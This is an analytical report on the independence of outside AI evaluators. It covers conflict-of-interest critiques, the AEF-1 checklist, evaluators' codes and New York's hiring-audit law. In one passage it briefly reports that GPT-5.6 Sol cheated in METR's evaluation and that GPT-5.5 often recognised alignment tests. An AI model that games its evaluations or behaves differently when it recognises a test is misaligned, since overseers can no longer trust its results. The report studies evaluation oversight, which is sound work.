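In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman traced links between AI companies, effective altruism charities and the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities help to create evaluation organisations, and that staff move freely among all three. He thinks these connections make the evaluators' independence hard to believe.

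Bak-Coleman gives two examples of people with several such connections. Rajiv Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He then worked at a university research centre and a grant-making charity, and co-founded a forecasting institute, all three of which Bak-Coleman links to effective altruism.

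Bak-Coleman judges these ties by METR's own test for conflicts of interest. Under that test, staff consider whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published the full details of a potential conflict. He suggests imagining the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an inspector called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would accept that the inspector was independent just because the oil money reached it through a charity.

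METR designed its test for conflicts of interest among staff working on a particular assessment, and Bak-Coleman applies it to a whole network of donors and former colleagues. This seems fair as a question about public trust, since a donor's interests can matter as much as an employee's. But a donor's influence is less direct. An employee with shares in a developer gains personally if a favourable report raises the share price. A donor's shares would affect a report only if the donor wanted a favourable result, the evaluator knew or guessed this, and someone changed the work because of it.

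Donors can also influence evaluation more simply, by funding people who already share their view of the risks. Nobody then has to bend a finding to please them. Organisations with other priorities stay small or never start, and the evaluators who remain sincerely study what the donors consider important. If this is happening, the effects will be hard to see in any single report, but they would show up as harms that nobody has tested for.

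### How far the replies answer it

The most direct reply is that METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so it has no fee to lose by publishing bad news. This is an important difference from the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whose clients chose and paid them. The absence of fees doesn't address Bak-Coleman's point about donors, but a donor who also invests in AI is at least not the company whose model METR is evaluating.

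The movement of staff is harder to avoid, because for years AI companies have been the main place to learn how frontier models work. An evaluator who has never trained one may not know how to draw out its abilities or where a company's account of its own safeguards is likely to be weak. A rule against hiring former employees could make evaluators more independent but less accurate. Former employees also differ in their views of the company. Barnes told Time that she had been one of the most openly critical people at OpenAI and that she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside.

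But the shortage of skills justifies only some of this overlap. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in its published guidelines that a proper evaluation needs experts in subjects such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. Many of those experts have never worked for an AI company. A shortage of people who understand how to train large models doesn't explain their absence from an evaluation team.

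That group is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges it as an exception to the pattern he describes. The wider field is more varied than the forum because it also includes venture-backed businesses, consulting firms and government institutes. These evaluators are unlikely to share one set of beliefs about AI, which should make it harder for all of them to miss the same thing. But some have ties of their own, such as Accenture's arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools, so including them adds different conflicts of interest as well as different methods.

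Bak-Coleman documents ties but gives no example of one that changed a finding. He partly accepts this limit, writing that he is concerned with structure and public legitimacy as well as actual influence. More disclosure and different donors might be enough if evaluators are accurate but distrusted, but if the ties distort their findings, someone needs to check the work itself.

Medicine has an example of stronger evidence. Bak-Coleman links to a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, of whether industry-sponsored drug and device studies reach more favourable results than others. Such a comparison needs many studies, some with the tie being studied and some without. AI has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, they rarely assess the same thing under the same conditions, and until recently their reports seldom disclosed their ties.

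Individual reports provide some evidence against a crude version of the charge. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.5 often recognised an alignment test. A developer would presumably have preferred that neither result be published. Evaluators will therefore publish some unwelcome facts, but readers can't see which tests they decided not to run or which sentences they softened.

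### Wanting to be let back in

The most direct claim that evaluators hold back comes from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind two auditing bills that became law in 2026. She told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful, "because we want them to let us back in," and wondered what they were avoiding saying to keep their access and contracts.

Her account is second-hand. She named no evaluator, and it is unclear from her remark how many had told her this or whether any had left out a finding. Being careful might mean hiding a danger, or only wording a criticism politely. As a sponsor of legislation on auditors, she also had a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, the motive she describes fits other accounts. Interviewees told Staufer and colleagues that developers grant access to their models voluntarily, and NPR describes a lopsided power dynamic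 between evaluators and the companies.

If she is right, refusing payment solves only part of the problem. An evaluator that can't get access to the next model has little to publish and may lose donors, staff and influence. In the inequality for candour, p × V > B, continued access is therefore part of B, the gain from leniency, even when the evaluator is unpaid. That access could be worth more to a research nonprofit than a fee would be to a large consulting firm with thousands of other clients.

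Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the current arrangement to the ratings shopping that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would help evaluators who depend on fees from the companies they assess, but it would do much less for METR, which charges developers nothing and still needs their permission to test an unreleased model.

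## The codes evaluators have written for themselves

Evaluators who need a developer's permission to test its models can still agree among themselves on the terms they will accept, and several groups have put such terms in writing. The best known is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published with a checklist on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites AEF-1 as a sign of emerging consensus on the conditions outside evaluators need. Algorithm auditors, government institutes and AI developers have also written codes, and they don't all agree on what an outside evaluator is for.

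### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must control the analysis, be open about methods, and have enough time, computing power and access to the model. Other clauses deal with the evaluator's ties to AI companies.

The access requirement is the closest of these to a precise rule. Evaluators must at least be able to send the model queries of their own choosing, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. Anyone who knows the arrangement can say whether the developer allowed open-ended queries, but deciding whether that was enough for a particular test takes judgement. For example, Apollo Research read GPT-5.5's reasoning to learn how often the model recognised an alignment test, and ordinary query access may not include that reasoning.

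The requirements on resources are open-ended. Evaluators should have adequate computing power for exploratory testing and sufficient time for a thorough assessment, but more of either nearly always helps. When the UK institute raised its computing budget in a cyber test to 100 million tokens, the model's performance was still improving, so it is hard to say what budget would have been adequate. Ten days' notice before a release might be sufficient time to repeat a familiar test but far too little to design a new one.

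Evaluators must also control the scope, methods and presentation of their work. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a contractual right to block some conclusions, and only an informal understanding kept it from using that right. The requirement leaves open whether to judge control by the developer's conduct, in which case METR had control over its conclusions, or by the contract, in which case it didn't. The contract seems the better guide, because a developer is most likely to abandon an informal understanding when a finding is damaging.

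*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the clauses on independence. One has the evaluator confirm that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Ownership is easy to check, but "control" is harder to define. A developer that supplies half of an evaluator's income could have a great deal of influence over it without owning it.

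AEF-1 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." It also has more specific items, including whether a competitor of the developer holds equity in the evaluator and whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. These have yes-or-no answers, though it is somewhat uncertain who counts as a direct competitor.

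Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. Outsiders can compare some of the answers with investment announcements and staff biographies, but usually only the evaluator and the developer know how much access and time the evaluator had. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluators and has no legal power over them, so a breach would mainly damage an evaluator's reputation. The Forum wrote in its open letter of September 2026 that conditions like those in AEF-1 should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which suggests that it did not think they were enforced enough.

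Even so, a self-completed form is better than the silence about conflicts that Staufer and colleagues found in outside evaluators' reports. The form takes almost no effort to complete, and a false "No" on it is a definite misstatement that a critic can expose. But it covers only the conditions of the work, and an evaluator could meet all of them and still choose the wrong tests.

### Who has used it

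The Forum names three early adopters. METR included a completed checklist in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, whose subjects included OpenAI. Transluce applied the standard to its evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health. The Forum cites the general principles of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, rather than a particular evaluation. Those principles are a promise about future work, which is harder to check than a completed checklist.

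This is a modest start, and Transluce adopted a standard from a group it had founded. Adoption by a consulting firm, or by an evaluator that had to turn down a contract to comply, would be stronger evidence that AEF-1 changes behaviour.

Adan and colleagues used AEF-1 to assess other people's work. They examined eight evaluations in which African researchers were evaluators, and found that none documented all the minimum conditions for those researchers. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so.

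The evaluators fell short of AEF-1 for different reasons. Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project, came closest. Both controlled their own design, data and publication, but Sunbird depended on a foundation grant and SAfriSenti on university hardware and volunteer annotators. Uhura, a benchmark in African languages, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors had ties to a model provider. A reader worried about bias has much more reason to worry about Uhura's arrangement than about SAfriSenti's. Counting the criteria each one met would hide this difference, because AEF-1 covers both what evaluators can afford and whom they depend on.

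Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator has enough access to be worth assessing. A developer that gives evaluators no access therefore produces no failed checklists. If readers judge developers by the checklists attached to evaluations of their models, the most secretive company could have the cleanest record.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

In December 2026 Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1's questions about conflicts are full of loopholes. He illustrates this with a story about a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluation organisation. Their father's charity funds the organisation, and their father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific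 question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

His most convincing objection is that the checklist asks only about staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer, so someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract or has a job offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before submission.

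Bak-Coleman gives several real examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, but his recent employment does not appear in the report's checklist. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its report on GPT-4o before he co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of how GPT-4o and other models handle mental health. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".

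The general clause complicates the charge, because a pending job offer from the company under review is plainly a potential conflict of interest. An evaluator who hid one would break AEF-1 even though no question asks about it. Bak-Coleman says only that no *specific* question would catch it. But people who fill in forms tend to answer just the questions in front of them. As with the accounting rule on leases, people given a precise test may consider nothing beyond it, even when a broader principle also applies.

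Asking about the previous four years would fix most of this. Evaluators could still hire former developers, whose skills they need, because AEF-1 would only require them to disclose the connection. Experiments in which disclosure made advisers more biased are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they don't justify leaving the connection off the form.

The objection about competitors is also correct on the wording, because the clause on control mentions only the developer whose system is under evaluation. It would not stop OpenAI from controlling an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. Such an evaluator might be too harsh, or, if Anthropic also controlled OpenAI's evaluator, the companies could trade favourable evaluations. Bak-Coleman's real example is weaker. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and in November 2026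 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

When two American heart associations write medical guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule, for instance by letting a colleague with ties to a rival explain a technical point but not write the conclusion.

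For relatives, AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant holds directly. The sister in Bak-Coleman's story falls outside that group, and he thinks friends and colleagues also get too little attention. Evaluators can't list the investments of everyone they know, so a standard needs a limit. It would be reasonable to add parents and siblings and leave friendships to the general clause.

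He also objects that the Forum's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The clause on control doesn't cover a donor who only owns shares in the developer, though the general clause might, depending on how it is interpreted. Evaluators could solve this simply by asking every large donor about such holdings and publishing the answers, though they might lose some donations.

The lure of future access is a different sort of problem. Every evaluator who wants to test a developer's next model has this conflict of interest, so readers would learn nothing from seeing it disclosed. METR accepts no payment for its work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that developers give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator knows that a developer could withdraw these, even if the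 developer never threatens to. Only someone with power over the developer can remove this conflict, by guaranteeing evaluators access whatever their last report concluded.

Bak-Coleman also compares AEF-1, at about 19 pages, unfavourably with the medical journal editors' committee's conflict-of-interest policy, which is about a page long. The comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access, resources and methods. His criticism of AEF-1's sources is stronger. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, about a third are to the authors' own work, and he sees no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest. Medicine had already answered several of the questions that AEF-1 misses.

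The Forum has mostly answered this argument indirectly. After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence. AEF-1's title describes its conditions as a minimum, and the Forum acknowledged in its September letter that "far more work will be necessary". But calling the standard a minimum is a weak defence when it omits questions that journals routinely ask.

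### The September letter

The Forum published its letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on 18 September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for outsiders to work inside them. It had over 100 signatories at first and later over 200, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AEF-1 gives evaluators a way to report the conditions they worked under, while the letter tells developers what conditions to provide. It is considerably more demanding:

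| Subject | AEF-1 | September letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the evaluator | None by the developer under review | No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator |
| Access | Open-ended queries, and ideally model internals | The same as the developer's own highly privileged employees |
| Reporting | Evaluator controls the presentation of results | Full editorial control, with time-limited redactions on listed grounds |
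| Range of views | Applies to a single evaluation | Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree |

The letter closes the loophole on competitors, at least for outright control. It may not cover a minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire, because such a stake may not count as owning or governing.

Its condition on differing viewpoints addresses shared blind spots, which better disclosure can't remove. The signatories also want evaluators to be free to report how they differ from one another and from the company's employees, which would make it harder for a developer to hide a disagreement by publishing only a joint conclusion. But their conditions still let the developer choose the evaluators, so it could pick several who think alike.

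The letter also partly addresses the problem of future access. It says that developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and that evaluators should have funding they can expect to keep. It does not explain how anyone would prove retaliation, and a developer that stops working with a critic can always say it needed different expertise.

Much of the wording still requires judgement. Redactions must be "time-limited", but the letter doesn't specify a number of days. The permitted grounds include intellectual property, security and public safety, and a company could classify much embarrassing material as intellectual property. Evaluators' access should match that of senior employees, who presumably are also monitored to some extent. GovAI lists possible controls such as company-managed devices, activity logs and escorted access, but warns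 that too much control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine their independence. A log that protects trade secrets can also reveal to the developer which problem an evaluator is close to finding.

Many of the signatories, including the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and other organisations that evaluate models, would benefit from these conditions, under which companies would give evaluators more access, more reliable funding and more freedom to publish. Their interest is no reason to reject the conditions, most of which match what other fields have learned, but it helps explain why the letter is more detailed about what companies owe evaluators than about who should check the evaluators' work.

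Kalkar and colleagues object to the emphasis on embedding. They argue that evaluation on developers' terms reinforces a narrow focus on what developers need and neglects the businesses and public that use AI. Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors, also signed the letter. The two positions are compatible, because the letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers. Bak-Coleman traces the idea of embedding to resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In the United States, those inspectors work for the regulator, so they don't need the plant's approval to return.

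### Codes with other authors

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors and the Seville Declaration represent an older approach of building a profession with training and certification. Unlike AEF-1, which describes the conditions of a particular evaluation, a certificate describes the person or firm carrying it out. Certification could help clients avoid incompetent auditors, which matters more as laws create demand for audits. But certified pollution auditors in Gujarat still reported false readings for the clients who paid them. Certification also appeals to people already established in a field, since it can keep competitors out.

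Government institutes are mainly interested in measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute says agreement on good methods should make evaluations easier to compare.

The governments also present shared methods as a way to build trust and support "confident adoption", and describe third-party evaluators as crucial to it. A government that wants businesses to use AI has reason to prefer evaluations that reassure them, though it also has reason to want those evaluations to be accurate. The network's former name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the change fits its new emphasis on measurement.

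The institutes left several questions open. The UK AI Security Institute reports that participants in their discussions asked which measures evaluators with limited time should put first, what they should keep secret, and how flexible a report template should be. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* partly answers the question about secrecy. It says evaluators should document their methods, the configuration they tested and the uncertainty in their results, but withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or make the test less valid. An evaluator might therefore publish a method but keep the test questions private. The paper does not list commercial embarrassment as a reason to withhold details, but evaluators themselves judge whether a detail is dangerous.

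AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has proposed a scale of assurance levels instead of a single minimum standard. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. Its founding framework, which has 47 co-authors, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to information that developers don't publish. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer.

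The scale is useful because a reader who sees only the word "audited" might assume far more checking than took place. According to RockCyber, a security blog, AVERI sets AAL-1 as the minimum for now and asks the leading companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. AVERI considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, which means that, by its own account, nobody can yet provide the kind of audit the public would most want of a company it didn't trust.

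Even the lower levels require auditors to decide whether they have seen enough to justify the label, and developers would prefer a higher one. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that will make audits compulsory for the largest developers, which would increase demand for the methods AVERI is developing. Brundage may well support both the bill and the methods because he thinks the risks are serious, but outsiders should still test whether auditors who use the scale assign the same level to the same evidence.

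Developers give outside evaluators a smaller role. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, describes risk assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as work that internal teams do in two stages, assessing first a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm the results, add an independent method or supply expertise the company lacks. Member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and the developer usually decides when that is.

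This description makes some practical sense, since internal teams know the systems best and can test them throughout development. But an outsider called in to confirm the company's findings has little chance to investigate questions the company never asked. The September letter gives evaluators a wider scope, including real-world incidents and the company's training, deployment and oversight.

Developers have also tried to turn their customs into formal standards. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to draw on the emerging practices of the Forum's members, including their report on third-party assessments, when drafting its standard for testing and evaluating AI. Standards bodies need practical experience, and developers have more of it than anyone. But if evaluators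 and the public don't contribute as much, a practice that suited the companies could become the test of whether they are behaving responsibly.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is more technical, and its advice on lower bounds, disqualified successes and harnesses doesn't simply serve OpenAI's interests. A better harness makes its model look more impressive to customers, but it can also push the model closer to a capability threshold that requires costly safeguards. The advice is sound for anyone trying to find out what a model can do. Relying on the developer's harness alone would be less sound, because an evaluator could miss whatever the developer missed.

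### Who holds evaluators to a code

These codes broadly agree that outside evaluation is valuable, that evaluators should explain their methods and that some information has to stay confidential. They differ mostly on who makes the decisions that no code can settle in advance. Evaluators want to choose their methods and control their reports. Developers want to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate. A certified profession would decide who is fit to do the work. Each group has relevant knowledge but tends to reserve these decisions for itself.

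Kalkar and colleagues would take some of that discretion away from evaluators. They argue that lawmakers should set the criteria for which systems need outside verification, and that evaluators should not decide which risks justify regulation, partly to guard against evaluators who let their own beliefs determine what counts as dangerous. A separate body would decide which organisations qualify and check that they still meet the requirements.

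They also propose a rule that the existing codes could adopt without waiting for such a body. With every finding, evaluators should state the system's version, the permitted and excluded uses, and anything they did not examine. A finding should not automatically apply to a new version or setting. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports and found no statement in any of them of what would make the findings out of date. The rule would be unusually easy to enforce, because any reader could see whether the required information was there.

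The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one organisation to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Combining the two roles could make the code enforceable, because an evaluator who concealed a job offer could lose both accreditation and income. It would also mean that an evaluator who published an unwelcome finding did not have to ask the developer for the next payment. The clearinghouse would then have enough power to need supervision itself, especially if the same few evaluators advised it on whom to accredit. It still could not get anyone into a developer's offices without the developer's consent or a law that required it.

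## Audits required by law, and what the law leaves open

New York City was the first place in the world to make companies hire outside auditors for commercial AI systems. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Auditors and their clients still had a great deal to decide in practice, so two auditors with the same data could report different results even though the law prescribes a formula.

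### The calculation New York requires

New York City's AI hiring law requires an employer using a covered tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

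Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. A group's impact ratio is its own selection rate divided by the highest group's rate:

impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For those, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

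American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention they call the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the number, although the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This usually happened because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. The law lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they could reasonably disagree about whether such a group can still set the highest rate.

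This choice can change the result. In the following invented example, 15 of 1,000 applicants are Pacific Islanders, and they have the highest selection rate.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio if the smallest group can be the comparison | Ratio if it can't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Black | 385 | 154 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
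| Pacific Islander | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The ratio for Black applicants falls well below the four-fifths convention on one reading and just meets it on the other, though neither auditor has made an arithmetic mistake.

Missing information creates more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but the ratios cover only the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could distort the results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

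s / (a + x) to (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the reported ratio for women is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 0.30, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool instead selected all 50, the ratio would be about 1.27.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that these applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure was 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios that employers publish to two decimal places.

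### What auditors and clients decided for themselves

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's detailed rules still leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working under the law to find out how they handled these problems (*Auditing Work*, 2024). They invited 42 people, and some auditors with published audits declined, so the sample may favour those most comfortable discussing their methods.

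The choice of data left room for manipulation. One auditor said the official guidance on sampling was so thin that anyone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor and others said they would never do it. They may well have kept to that professional norm, but readers of the published summary can't check whether they did.

Clients could also bias the data even when auditors acted in good faith. One interviewee said some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after the initial results showed a problem. If clients add data only after a bad result, some results that were bad by chance will improve, but those that were good by chance won't be rechecked. The published ratios will then look better on average than they should.

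Some practices broke the written rules because people needed data to fill in a table. The city forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that people still did so, often from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

When an employer lacks enough real data, the law permits "test data". Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used it. In one report, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Both audits contained the required ratios, but those ratios may be unrelated to how the tool treats applicants.

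Auditors also had to decide what made them independent. The law rules out a financial stake in the result, but the interviewees took on four roles: preparing companies for an audit, performing it, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone else had done the audit properly. Some did several of these. Two rejected the title of auditor because they thought it was incompatible with giving advice, while others saw no conflict. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called that independent.

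Auditors can have good reason to work closely with a client. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients needed help managing their data better before they could be audited well. But an auditor who has advised on the data has a motive to judge the data sound. Two interviewees pointed out that American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 could have included a similar rule, which would have been much easier to apply than a general demand for independence.

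For some purposes, the law also put the duty to audit on the wrong company. Most employers rent their hiring software, but the vendor holds much of the data and has no obligation under the law. Auditors described vendors' reluctance to share it as one of their biggest obstacles. The city allows vendors to pool data from several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. An applicant to one of these companies usually couldn't tell how much of the evidence concerned that company's own hiring.

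A few firms' habits could have a large effect on this market, since three auditors, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced 56% of the 44 audit reports. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of performing these audits, proposes that auditors translate a law into a public list of conditions that they can judge unambiguously from evidence. Readers could then see which interpretation an auditor had used. But if each firm writes its own list, a client can still look for an auditor whose list it prefers.

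### Who published an audit, and who checked

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audits from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The 373 employers for which they found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs.

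The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. The city's definition is met when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and correctly reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. Outsiders don't know how much weight an employer gives the output, so they can't show that a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

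Employers had good reason to interpret the law narrowly. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that used a published audit as evidence could cost far more. An employer with a bad result might therefore be better off risking the fine than publishing the audit. This may help explain why 96% of the ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. But 53% of the audits in the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

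The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper reports that the city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When they called the city's public hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department.

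*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives more detail. They write for DCI, which performs the audits the law requires and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces it. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. One test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

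The city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and some of the 17 problems might turn out to be minor. But its reviewers had not used the department's written enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The staff's custom of working without the workbook probably explains much of the difference between the city's conclusion and the 17 problems.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (November 2026), the department has since gained a new commissioner and a bigger budget and is increasing enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. Audit results may also come to carry more legal weight. In December 2025 the state amended its human rights law to say that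 a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers about continuing to use a tool after an audit has found such effects.

New York's precise rule did determine some of what auditors reported. Nearly every audit gave impact ratios, and nearly all gave them only for the categories the law listed, leaving out disability and age. Auditors followed custom in choosing which data to put into the formula and often which group to use as the comparison. But employers' own reading of the law had the largest effect, because it determined whether an audit took place at all.

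### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much more open-ended task. It requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly audits of their compliance with the law, including broad duties to assess and reduce risks to society. No ratio can establish whether a platform has done enough. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that the EU's rules for these audits tell auditors to analyse the risks and choose their methods accordingly. The audit firm therefore decides which tests to run.

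The same paper describes two broad methods, direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, and indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor reviews the company's evidence and procedures. To judge whether a video platform protects children from harmful material, one firm might create accounts that imitate children's and record what the platform recommends to them. Another might review the platform's risk assessment, its test records and the minutes of the meetings where managers discussed them.

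Both auditors could defend their choice as a response to the risks. Reviewing records is quicker and can cover more of a huge platform, but it offers less protection against rubber-stamping. Test accounts could reveal harm that the company missed, though only in situations the auditors thought to try. A platform might therefore pass one audit and fail the other without changing anything.

Auditors' customs therefore have more influence here than in New York, where every auditor at least had to calculate the same kind of number. The customs may also differ. Groves and colleagues found that the management consultancies offering audits under laws such as the Digital Services Act were not working under Local Law 144 in 2023. A consultancy used to examining a client's internal controls will probably find reviewing records more natural than a software tester would.

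### How much access is "appropriate"?

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI applies to models closer to those METR and Apollo Research test. Its signatories agree to use qualified external evaluators and give them "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. The Code says only that it may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. AEF-1 has a similar problem with "sufficient" access.

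Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to a model, based on a common distinction, and match each to one of the Code's phrases. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to different possible words. With white-box access, an evaluator can examine the internal workings fully and retrain the model.

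| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

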